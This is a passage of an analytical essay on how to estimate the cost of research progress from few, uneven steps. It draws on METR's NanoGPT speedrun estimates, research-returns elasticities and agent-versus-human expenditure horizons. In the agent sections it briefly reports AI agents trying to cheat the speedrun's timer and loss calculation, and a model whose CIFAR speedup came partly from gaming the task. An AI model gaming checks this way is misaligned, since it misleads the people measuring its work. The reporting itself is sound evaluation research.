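The log normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, fitted best in most cases. If we assume the values follow it exactly, we can calculate *c* from the share of the top tenth, then use the error formula to find how many innovations are needed to reduce the error to 20%.

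| Innovations | Number in the data | Share of value in the top 10% | Number needed for a 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the US, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | about 110 |
| Startups backed by venture capital | 383 | 62% | about 310 |
| German patents | 772 | 88% | about 10,000 |
| Patents licensed by six US universities, 1991 | 350 | 93% | about 50,000 |

Only the startup sample is large enough to meet the standard. The numbers for patents are rough, because a small change in the top tenth's share changes *c* a lot, but hundreds of patents are clearly far too few.

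One of the data sets shows how much can depend on a few cases. Scherer and colleagues tracked a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each of 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the investments were worth $534,580, slightly more than if the same money had been put in the NASDAQ index. Three companies, Adobe, Amgen and Concord Computing, made up 39% of this total. An investor who missed those three would have ended up about a third behind the index. Scherer and colleagues had overlooked Microsoft when they searched for companies, and $1,000 invested in it would have become $129,958. Including it would have raised the total by 24%.

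#### Averages that never settle

If the tail is too heavy, no sample is large enough to estimate the rate reliably. In a pure Pareto distribution, a smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. When *a* is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so *c* is infinite and the error formula no longer applies. When *a* is 1 or less, the average is also infinite.

Scherer and colleagues estimated the exponent *a* for roughly the most valuable quarter of each data set. Their estimates were below 1 for all the patents and startups, and 1.22 and 1.36 for two groups of drugs. With an exponent of 0.65, typical of the university royalties, each tenfold increase in the number of innovations collected would make the average about 3.5 times as high. The total would be only about 2.9 times the largest single value on average, whether there were a thousand innovations or a million. Project B, with its equal finds,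 looks smooth once its budget reaches $10 million, but a project with this kind of tail would look lumpy at any budget. With an exponent of 1.22, the average settles, but halving its error takes about 47 times as many innovations instead of four times as many.

The true tails are probably not this heavy at the largest values. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, also found the data closer to log normal than to Pareto, and the average of log-normal data eventually settles as the sample grows. And an invention's earnings are limited by what its customers can spend. But in a sample of a few hundred, the two distributions can be hard to tell apart in the upper tail, where the difference matters most.

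Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments shouldn't judge a technology programme harshly for having many failures, and should look instead at its few big successes. This is sensible advice about what to value, but an assessment made this way depends on very few cases. They also noted that substantial variability remains even across a large number of projects, so two equally good programmes could have very different records.

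These figures may not apply as well to research scores such as training time or a proved bound, because profits also depend on the size of the market. Scherer and colleagues simulated 156 firms, using success rates from an earlier study of industrial projects and giving every project the same potential profit. On average, a project had a 57% chance of meeting its technical goals, if so a 65% chance of being brought to market, and then a 74% chance of making an adequate profit. The top tenth earned only 24% of the total, far less than in any of the real data. Much of the skew in profits therefore probably comes from differences in what success is worth, and technical scores may vary less. The speedrun fits this, since its largest step was about a tenth of the gain, which means 1 + *c*² can't be much more than 6, compared with about 400 for the German patents.

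### What happens when the model is wrong

Real research doesn't progress at a constant rate, as the speedrun's slow start to 2025 shows. If the chance of a step per dollar changes over time but the steps are otherwise independent, the error formula still gives the error in the average rate over the whole period. But projecting that average forward no longer works. Someone who used the speedrun's pace in the summer of 2025 to predict its pace in the autumn would have been badly wrong, however many steps they had counted.

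The rate is even harder to estimate when steps depend on each other, because one improvement may lead to a burst of others. The insurers' version of the formula allows for this by replacing the 1 in 1 + *c*² with the variance of the number of claims divided by its average. In the car insurance data that Mayerson and colleagues used, this ratio was 1.18, which raised the number of claims needed only from 4,713 to 4,913.

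Research could be much more bunched than that. Suppose every breakthrough immediately brings three refinements of the same size. The ratio of variance to mean is then 4, and estimating the rate with a 20% error takes 100 steps, or 25 bursts of four. The error depends on the number of independent bursts, so if the speedrun's 63 steps came from 16 separate ideas, it would be at least 25%. The upper limit on the rate after a failed project also rises, from 3/*x* to 12/*x* steps per dollar.

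Dependence can also make progress more predictable. In a chain of ten stages costing $10,000 each on average, the total cost varies much less than the cost of a single lucky find. If a new chain begins whenever one ends, the error after three finds is 18%, compared with 58% for purely random finds. Spending $157,000 without a success is also enough to reject an average cost of $100,000 with 95% confidence, whereas with purely random finds it would take $300,000. Researchers can use this only if they know the stages, because three finds are too few to show whether they came from a chain or from luck.

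In all these cases, if two problems have the same average rate and the same pattern of arrivals, the one with steps ten times as large needs ten times the budget. The figure of 25, however, is too low for bunched or unequal steps and too high for regular ones.

However, more spending can't remove every error. Suppose something affects a whole period, such as a new software tool or an unusually talented group of contributors, and in a typical period this moves the rate 30% away from its long-run average. Observing thousands of steps in one period would measure that period's rate precisely, but the estimate of the long-run rate would still typically be off by at least 30%. Only observing more periods can reduce that error.

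Errors in expenditure work in a similar way. METR had an AI model estimate the hours behind each speedrun record. On six records, contributors reported 1.58 times as many hours as the model estimated, so METR multiplied the total by that factor. Its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to an error of about 23%, whereas chance would cause an error of only 13% if the 63 steps were equal. More speedrun records wouldn't make the factor more precise unless their contributors also reported their hours. The factor cancels out when comparing the rate in two periods of the contest, as long as the model underestimates the hours by the same proportion in both.

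## How is the cost of progress by human researchers estimated?

There are two main ways to estimate the cost of progress by human researchers. One is to divide what people spent on a series of improvements by the total gain, as METR did for the NanoGPT speedrun. The other is to compare how fast a field's efficiency and its research effort have grown. Both require a record of effort, which few fields have.

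METR's figure of $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time comes from two interviews and a language model's guesses, because METR had no log of the contestants' hours.

### Six records from memory

METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records between them, and asked how long they had spent on six of those records.

| Record | Cut in training time | Hours, with the contributor's range | Hours per 1% |
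|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20 to 35) | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12 to 24) | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3 to 8) | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30 to 60) | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20 to 40) | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20 to 40) | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

The cost per 1% varied about 14-fold. Record 43 was a one-line change from an existing paper, and it worked after about two attempts. Record 38 also came from a paper, but it didn't help until the contributor happened to find a better learning rate. For record 34, about 20 of the 25 hours were spent exploring the model's behaviour, mostly by trying ideas that failed.

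If the contributors had all overestimated or all underestimated their hours, by as much as their own ranges allow, the true average would be between 11 and 21 hours per 1%.

### A language model's estimate for the rest

To cover the whole contest, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code changes, discussion and timing logs for each record, and asked how long one experienced engineer would have needed for research, implementation and experiments. In the prompt, METR warned that a five-line change might represent weeks of work and asked the model to allow for dead ends.

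The model's estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. METR also had it estimate each saved change within a record separately and added these up. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.88, but this only shows that the model was consistent. For the six records from the interviews, the model estimated about 90 hours in total, while the contributors reported 142. Its estimates for individual records were poor. For example, it estimated about 7 hours for record 46, but the contributor reported 40, much of it spent reading papers before submitting a fairly small patch.

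METR therefore multiplied the model's hours by 142/90, or 1.58. This gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The wage corresponds to a salary of $300,000, which METR considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. METR left out computing costs because each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them in total. That is about $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour.

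The method gives about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, for the whole contest. Roughly the first $50,000 took the contest to record 19, at about $200 for each 1% cut in the time. The remaining $200,000 cut the time by another 57%, which is equivalent to 84 successive cuts of 1% at about $2,400 each.

### What smoothness buys

No record since number 19 cut the time by more than 8%, so leaving out the largest would raise the estimated cost per 1% by at most about 11%. METR could therefore use six records to calibrate the others.

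There have been 63 steps since record 19. If the standard deviation of their sizes equals the mean (*c* = 1), the error from counting them is √(2/63), or 18%. The error in the correction factor is larger, at about 23%. METR estimated this error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing six records at random from the original six, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the factor each time. The resulting 95% interval for the cost of a 1% improvement is about $1,600 to $3,900. The interval doesn't account for mistakes that both contributors might share, such as forgetting short sessions.

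Together the two errors come to about 29%. Perfect timesheets would reduce this to 18%, while doubling the number of records would reduce it only to 26%. So better data on hours would improve the speedrun estimate more than additional records would.

For a lumpy problem, counting adds more error than uncertain spending does. If Project B has made one find and its spending is uncertain by 23%, the total error is about 103%, and knowing the spending exactly would reduce it only to 100%. If steps vary as much as those assumed for the speedrun, counting is the larger source of error until there have been about 38 steps.

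### How steady is the price?

METR found that the cost of a 1% improvement had stayed about the same since record 19. This surprised METR, because ideas usually get harder to find. Both contributors said they hadn't become quicker at finding improvements. Their tools and intuition had got better, but there were fewer good ideas left.

The rest of the evidence that progress took a steady amount of effort is weaker than it looks, and METR itself calls the conclusion "very weak". The model's estimates of the hours behind each record had almost no correlation with how late the record came or how much time it saved. METR points out that the estimates still varied a lot, so the model wasn't just repeating one number. But if the estimated hours are unrelated to anything else about the records, adding them up is much like assuming 20 hours for every record. The steady result then mostly reflects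 that records kept cutting the time by similar amounts. If contributors went through more failed ideas per record in 2026 than in 2025, these estimates might well not show it.

The model's estimates also implied that ideas imported from elsewhere took about two hours per 1%, and that ideas invented in the contest took about eight times as long. This result is partly circular, because METR's prompt described inventions as likely to have needed substantial time and had a place for each record's classification. The interviews don't show the same gap. The three records inspired by outside papers took 17 hours per 1%, and the other three took 13. However, all six came after record 30, when people had probably used up the easiest imports.

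### Fitting an elasticity

Economists usually summarise the cost of progress with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it is

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency *A*. For the speedrun, *A* could be training speed. *E* is research effort at a given time, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. The exponent *λ* describes how well effort adds up when more people work at once. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if *λ* is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 41% faster.

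The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research effort. If *λ* is 1, *r* is also the long-run elasticity of efficiency with respect to cumulative effort, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. That is twice as much effort when *r* = 1 and four times as much when *r* = 0.5.

METR's constant price corresponds to *β* = 0, where every doubling of speed costs the same, about $170,000. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the records can't rule out *β* = 1 even over the range METR studied. Speed rose about 1.5-fold from the middle of the first half of the period to the middle of the second, so with *β* = 1 the price of a 1% gain in speed would have risen by about half. But with only 31 or 32 steps in each half, chance alone causes an error of about 35% in the ratio of the two halves' prices. Progress is smooth enough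 to measure the average price, but measuring how the price is changing takes many more steps.

Including the early records also makes a big difference. The price per 1% improvement rose from about $200 in the first part of the contest to $2,500 in the second, which corresponds to a *β* of roughly 1.4.

#### Ways of fitting the equation

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways of estimating *r*. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For the chess program Stockfish, effort was measured by the number of tests run each day on the project's public testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an *r* of 2.4. A full statistical fit to 255 data points gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division works best when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially,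 and Stockfish's testing hadn't grown that steadily.

Even a long record can give a poor fit. Erdil and colleagues also looked at productivity in the United States from 1948 to 2014 and an estimate of the number of researchers. Both series rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data held only about as much information for telling *β* and *λ* apart as three independent observations would. The fit gave an *r* of about 0.25, but it couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

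#### Newer estimates for AI

For AI software, the main question is whether *r* is above 1. If it is, research done entirely by AI systems would keep speeding up unless something else held it back. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if *r* equals the average of three published estimates, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

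Those estimates come from Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, who used the number of published papers to measure effort. For language models, they also tried a measure that combined OpenAI's staff and computing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead divided the growth in efficiency, mainly the efficiency of running models, by the growth in staff at leading laboratories.

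| Estimate | Measure of effort | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Tests run | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | about 0.96 | not given |
| Tadepalli, AI models | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

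Only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for language models differ by a factor of two, largely because they measure effort differently. Measuring effort by papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. Measuring it by OpenAI's staff and computing leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*. Chan and colleagues argue that the true value might be lower, because computing power was growing rapidly over the same years and some of the progress that these estimates attribute to research may have come from larger training runs.

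#### What one large step does to the fit

Suppose research effort in a field rises tenfold while many small improvements double its efficiency. Dividing the logarithmic growth in efficiency by the logarithmic growth in effort gives an *r* of 0.30. If one breakthrough then doubles efficiency again, *r* becomes 0.60, and half of the estimate depends on a single event. If the breakthrough comes early, the slower progress afterwards looks like strongly diminishing returns, and if it comes late, it can hide diminishing returns.

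Stockfish had a jump like this in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues warn that a model whose random variation follows a bell curve can give biased results when the data contain such jumps, so they used a family of distributions that allows for rare, large jumps. They then tested whether including effort improved the model's predictions by fitting it to the first 80% of the data and predicting the rest. They chose 80% so that the jump fell in the first part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mostly on which version of the model happened to allow for larger jumps. Even the model fitted to the jump rarely produced one as large in simulations.

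Long stretches without progress cause a different problem, because the usual regression takes the logarithm of the growth rate, which is minus infinity if nothing has improved. Researchers can choose longer periods so that each contains some progress, but effort may change a lot within a long period. Erdil and colleagues call this fix "rather unprincipled".

For AI software, the data are too coarse to show jumps. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume progress was constant. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few innovations that work better in larger models. If so, these estimates of *r* depend on very few steps, and their published ranges are probably too narrow.

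### Effort that left no record

METR's interviews covered many of the failed ideas behind successful records, but didn't cover people who tried and never set a record. METR finds it "somewhat reassuring" that the top 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speedup, because this suggests it hasn't missed a large pool of people. I don't find this very convincing, since all 38 set at least one record. METR accepts that leaving out unsuccessful contributors makes its cost estimate too low. If they worked as many hours in total as the successful ones, the true cost would be $5,000 per 1%.

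The estimate also leaves out some of the successful contributors' own time. One of the two interviewees reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR didn't assign to any record. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the interviewees reported for the six records. Adding these 500 hours would raise the total for the whole contest by 30%.

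The cost of earlier research is also hidden, which is the main reason METR bases its cost estimate on records from number 19 onwards. METR believes most contributions were original by then. But when it classified the records in April 2026, it counted only 33% of those after the first 20 as invented in the contest. The others adapted or imported existing ideas.

This can matter a lot. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that in a sister contest with a larger model, most of the gain came essentially all at once, when people applied improvements from the smaller contest. On a cost curve, this would be a huge step at almost no expense, although people had already paid to develop the ideas elsewhere. Whether to include such costs depends on the question. A laboratory deciding how to spend its next $10,000 can use published research for free, so METR's choice makes sense for comparing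 humans with agents. An estimate of what the progress cost society would have to include the earlier work.

METR acknowledges that two interviews are few and that the true cost could be much higher or lower. It argues that if its estimate is wrong by a constant factor, the ranking of AI agents should stay roughly the same. That helps when comparing agents with each other, but the budget at which humans become better value than agents still depends heavily on the estimate.

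Missing effort affects the two methods differently. If half of all hours go unrecorded in every period, METR's price is half what it should be, but the elasticity doesn't change, because effort still grows by the same percentage. Leaving out research from before the contest changes the elasticity but not the $2,500 price. By METR's figures, cumulative spending since record 19 rose fivefold, from $50,000 to $250,000, while speed rose 2.3-fold, which gives an elasticity of about 0.5. If we add $1 million for earlier research to both totals, spending rose by only 19% and the elasticity is nearly 5.

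### A conjecture open for decades

Suppose a mathematician spends 10,000 hours proving a conjecture that has been open for 60 years. An estimate based on interviewing the mathematician would be $1.5 million, at METR's wage. But if 200 other people had each spent 500 hours on the conjecture without success, including their time would raise the cost to $16.5 million. Drug companies keep accounts for drugs that fail, but many failed attempts at a proof leave no papers. A language model given only the finished proof could not count those attempts.

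Both sources of error are large here. Even with perfect records of everyone's hours, an estimate based on a single success would leave a 220-fold range for the average effort needed to solve a conjecture like this one.

The elasticity method doesn't work if the score is just "solved" or "unsolved". The score stays at zero for 60 years and then jumps to one, so there is no percentage gain to compare with the growth in effort. Counting papers about the conjecture wouldn't help, because the problem is with the score.

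Incomplete records are less of a problem while a conjecture is still open. The 3/*x* rule for projects without a success still gives a lower limit on the average effort needed for a solution, and including any unrecorded effort would only raise that limit.

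## What happens when AI agents and humans are compared on cost?

When METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun in July 2026, human researchers overtook the best agent at a budget of about $3,300. METR found this point by plotting each agent's returns curve against a line for human researchers, which rises 1% for every $2,500. But if either curve has large steps, the two may cross several times or not at all, and the result can depend on when the test stops.

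### Where the curves cross, and where they are furthest apart

The crossing point is the agent's *expenditure horizon*. METR's review of capability metrics defines it as the largest *x* for which *A*(*x*) ≥ *H*(*x*), where *A*(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *H*(*x*) is the human's. The related *cost saving* is the largest gap between what a human would have to spend to match the agent's score and what the agent spent, or the maximum of *H*⁻¹(*A*(*x*)) − *x*.

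Suppose an agent gains 2% for its first $1,000 and nothing from further spending. A human needs $5,000 for the same gain, so the agent's horizon is $5,000 and its cost saving is $4,000. The saving is closer to what the agent is worth to a laboratory, which would stop using the agent after $1,000 and pay humans after that. METR prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and to estimate.

Both measures assume that the agent starts ahead and that its returns flatten sooner than the human's. An agent that stays ahead at every budget has no finite horizon, and if its lead keeps growing, the saving has no limit. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small change in either slope can also move the horizon a lot. If an agent has a 2% head start and gains 1% per $2,600, while a human gains 1% per $2,500, the human catches up at $130,000. If the agent instead gains 1% per $2,700, the human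 catches up at $67,500.

If agents come to outscore humans at every budget, we can still compare how much each spends to reach the same score. METR also suggests giving a price per 1% for agents, as it does for humans.

### Do agents' returns still flatten first?

The early evidence for this pattern came from RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues that compared agents with human experts on AI research problems. According to METR, agents did better at low budgets and humans did better at high ones, both on RE-Bench and on PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark. RE-Bench's cost comparison left out the computing used for experiments, which can be most of an agent's cost.

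By the second half of 2026, agents had beaten the human scores on many tasks of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that recent models beat the highest human baselines on many of its automated AI research tasks, so the company no longer gives those results much weight. Such baselines are usually scores that humans reached in a fixed time, such as 8 or 40 hours. If an agent beats a 40-hour score for less than the cost of 40 hours of human work, its horizon is at least $6,000 at METR's wage of $150 an hour. The result doesn't show whether humans would overtake the agent after 400 hours.

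METR tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic and found it markedly better than the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models for tasks like this one. It still judged Mythos 5.1 unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because feedback in much of that work is sparse and expensive. That judgment suggests that humans still outperform agents at large budgets, but METR based it mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, and did not measure returns curves for such projects.

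The longest runs come from Prime Intellect's August 2026 experiment, in which agents tried to reduce the number of training iterations from 3,290. The company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's result after a day and at the end of its best run.

| Model | Iterations saved in the first 24 hours | Iterations saved in total | Days | Saved per day after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
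| Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 | 23 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 50 | 58 | 3.7 | 3 |

All five agents slowed down after the first day, but only Muse Spark 1.1 nearly stopped improving. Fable 5 made half of its gain after the first day and ended 126 iterations short of the human record of 2,600. The table somewhat overstates the agents' performance because the company continued only the most promising runs.

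These results can't give an expenditure horizon because they don't include the cost of the human record. The same problem affects NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology that Prime Intellect describes. Agents in that test had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans made in five months. An agent could fall that far short and still be better value if the human work cost more than ten times as much.

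### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both of METR, developed a simple model of why agents might start fast and then stall. In the model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them, while an agent can reach only the lower ones, which it picks more cheaply.

Let *λ* be the share of apples within the agent's reach. If humans spend *h* and find apples at rate *r*, and agents spend *a* and find apples at rate *q*, then

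share remaining = *λe*^(−*rh* − *qa*) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*rh*).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick.

Suppose half the apples are within the agent's reach, the human rate is 1 per unit of spending, and the agent's rate is ten times the human rate. An agent working alone with spending *a* finds a share ½(1 − *e*^(−10*a*)) of the apples, which never exceeds 50%. A human working alone with spending *h* finds a share 1 − *e*^(−*h*).

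It makes sense to start with the agent and switch when the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a human. The agent's return on the next dollar is 5*e*^(−10*a*). The return from a human working on what the agent has left is ½*e*^(−10*a*) + ½. These are equal when *e*^(−10*a*) = 1/9, so the switch comes at *a* = ln(9)/10, or about 0.22 units of spending.

By then the agent has found 44% of the apples. A human would need 0.59 units to find as many, so the cost saving is about 0.37. The horizon is about 0.69, where the human also reaches 50%.

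| Spending | Agent alone | Human alone | Agent up to 0.22, then human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.22 | 44% | 20% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 91% |

The model resolves a puzzle that METR raises. If an agent does better than a human for $1,000, why not run it twice and get twice the gain? In the example, spending a second 0.69 units on the agent adds practically nothing, because the agent has already picked the apples it can reach, while spending the same amount again on a human adds another 25 percentage points.

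#### Speed and reach

If the agent is 20 times as fast as a human instead of ten, the horizon stays at 0.69, though the saving rises from 0.37 to 0.49. If its reach grows from half the apples to three-quarters, the horizon doubles to 1.39 and the saving rises to 0.95. For a fast agent, then, the horizon depends almost entirely on reach. METR's review cites a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which found that newer models improved mainly in which tasks they could do and how reliably they did them, and less in efficiency. If that holds generally, horizons should grow with new models.

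The agent's horizon also depends on who worked on the problem before. Earlier human work leaves it unchanged, because humans pick high and low apples in equal proportion, but earlier work by agents shortens it. Once an agent has spent 0.22 units in the example, only a tenth of the remaining apples are within reach, and an identical agent starting at that point would have a horizon of zero. This may have lowered METR's estimates a little, because the program its agents started from already included some AI-written improvements. METR had counted four speedrun records that credit an AI agent alongside a human.

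#### New apples

The model assumes that a human discovery never creates new low apples. This looks doubtful for the speedrun, since Cunningham notes that in practice a human discovery opens up room for agents to make further improvements.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that seem to have benefited from this. For about two weeks, two agents built on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked on the version of the contest that counts iterations. They used around 14,000 chip-hours, and people stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The Opus agent got down to 2,930 iterations, compared with the human record of 2,990. In one session the company required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents set records in the later sessions, where they combined and tuned methods that human contestants had recently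 published.

This supports the idea of limited reach. It also means that an agent's horizon on a problem could rise because humans made a discovery, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

### METR's agents on the speedrun

METR ran six models once each, starting from speedrun record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the model and the graphics chips for experiments. The agents had constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR considers this inefficient. The agents often declared themselves finished early, so METR encouraged them to keep going.

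METR set aside an earlier batch of runs, which had started from record 12, because the models appeared to know the improvements that humans had made later. One model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them.

#### Progress that vanished on re-testing

Training times vary from one run to the next, so an agent that tries many versions of a program will find some that look faster by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If all were equally fast and the timing error had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best would still appear about 0.9% faster than the average.

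METR therefore did at least 40 re-runs of every version with a claimed improvement, and of the three best versions from each $500 of spending. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with horizons of about zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, similar to the gain from one or two human records.

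The $3,300 horizon corresponds to 22 hours of human work. Cunningham and Shetty had earlier valued agents on such problems at about a week of human labour in one passage and around a month in another, based on what they called a very loose reading of the evidence.

Agents can also exploit the rules. After seeing agents try to cheat in earlier versions, METR took the timer and the loss calculation out of their control. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar problem in a contest to train an image classifier. The post's audit, which included 200 repeat runs, found that part of Fable's speedup came from gaming the task.

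#### Which improvements were worth keeping?

METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes the contest would accept. These are the largest ones, with the gains estimated during the runs.

| Agent | Change | Gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter training schedule, with a larger share for the last stage | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Opus 4.8 | Some layers look at less earlier text in the last stage | 0.6% | Accept, less general |
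| Opus 4.8 | Training continues past the schedule until the target is met | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights before the final test | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the model when the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster data loading | 0.4% | Accept, good |

The maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR estimates that the acceptable changes account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those changes alone give speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost about $2,250 and $1,250 in human labour.

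The agents' progress was lumpy even on this fairly smooth problem. Each model's gain came mostly from three changes of similar size. The earlier rule for estimating the error from a record gives 50–55% for both totals, so one run per model is not enough to show that Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5.

#### How the horizon moves with the human price

Because the human price is uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models with a lower price and a higher one.

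| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold rise in the human price makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. METR says the models keep roughly the same ranking, though GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest price. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit, so it depends on extrapolating the curve.

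Dividing each horizon by the human price gives the agent's gain at that budget. By this calculation, Opus 4.8 gained 0.12% after $120, 1.32% after $3,300 and 1.44% after $14,400. GPT-5.5 gained 0.92% after $2,300 and only 0.94% after $9,400. Both agents' gains were barely rising in the range where humans overtook them at the middle price.

Because of this flatness, cheaper experiments wouldn't raise the horizon much. If Opus 4.8 had made its 1.5% gain at no cost, its horizon would have been $3,750, which is what a human would need for the same gain. Errors in the human price change the horizon far more. If the true price were $5,000, as it would be if unsuccessful contestants had worked as many hours as successful ones, Opus 4.8's horizon would be around $7,000.

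### When the curves have steps

Suppose a human makes no progress on a problem until the cost reaches $25,000, then finds a 10% improvement and nothing more. If an agent finds a 12% improvement at $8,000, the human never overtakes it, so there is no finite horizon. If the agent's improvement is 6%, the human overtakes it at $25,000.

Suppose each of them later finds something else. The agent's total rises from 6% to 14% at $60,000, and the human's rises from 10% to 20% at $120,000.

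| Budget | Agent's gain | Human's gain | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $8,000 | 0% | 0% | Neither |
| $8,000 to $25,000 | 6% | 0% | Agent |
| $25,000 to $60,000 | 6% | 10% | Human |
| $60,000 to $120,000 | 14% | 10% | Agent |
| Over $120,000 | 14% | 20% | Human |

The lead switches between the AI agent and the human at $25,000, $60,000 and $120,000. METR defines the horizon as the last of these points, so it is $120,000, even though the human is ahead for much of the range below that. A tester who stopped at $50,000 would report a horizon of $25,000.

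The definition gives an even stranger result for an agent that can't do anything. The agent and the human both score zero until the human's first find at $25,000, so the agent does "at least as well" as the human up to that point and has a horizon of $25,000. Its horizon gets longer as the problem gets harder for humans.

When returns are lumpy, the cost saving can be the same for very different gains. If a human's score jumps from 0% to 10% after $25,000 of spending, reaching any score in between also costs $25,000. An agent that gains 1% for $8,000 therefore saves $17,000, the same as an agent that gains 10% for $8,000. The rule of switching to humans when the agent's next dollar achieves less than a human's also fails, because between steps the next dollar achieves nothing for either.

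METR avoids some of these problems by representing humans' average progress as a straight line that rises from the first dollar spent. This is reasonable for the speedrun, which has 63 recent steps to average. Nobody knows the slope for a problem that humans have advanced only once or twice.

Even with a reliable human line, the result can depend on luck if the agent improves in large steps. Suppose an agent improves the speedrun by 3% at a time and spends an average of $7,500 on each improvement. Its average cost is $2,500 per 1%, the same as a human's. But if each dollar is equally likely to produce an improvement, a $10,000 run has a 26% chance of ending without one. If the steps were 10% and cost $25,000 each on average, the chance would be 67%. METR's method would give a horizon of zero for a run without an improvement, even though the agent is as good as a human on average.

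#### A tree with one apple

The apple-picking model can also describe a problem that has a single large improvement, if *λ* is the chance that the agent can find it at all. With the same numbers as before, the agent either finds the improvement after an average of 0.1 units of spending or never finds it.

After 0.22 units without success, the chance that the improvement is within the agent's reach has fallen from 50% to 10%. The next dollar is then as likely to succeed with a human as with the agent, so this is still the right time to switch to the human. The agent and the human also still have equal chances of success at a budget of about 0.69 units. Measuring this crossing point would take many similar problems, not just one, with both humans and agents attempting each.

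### Marking agents pass or fail

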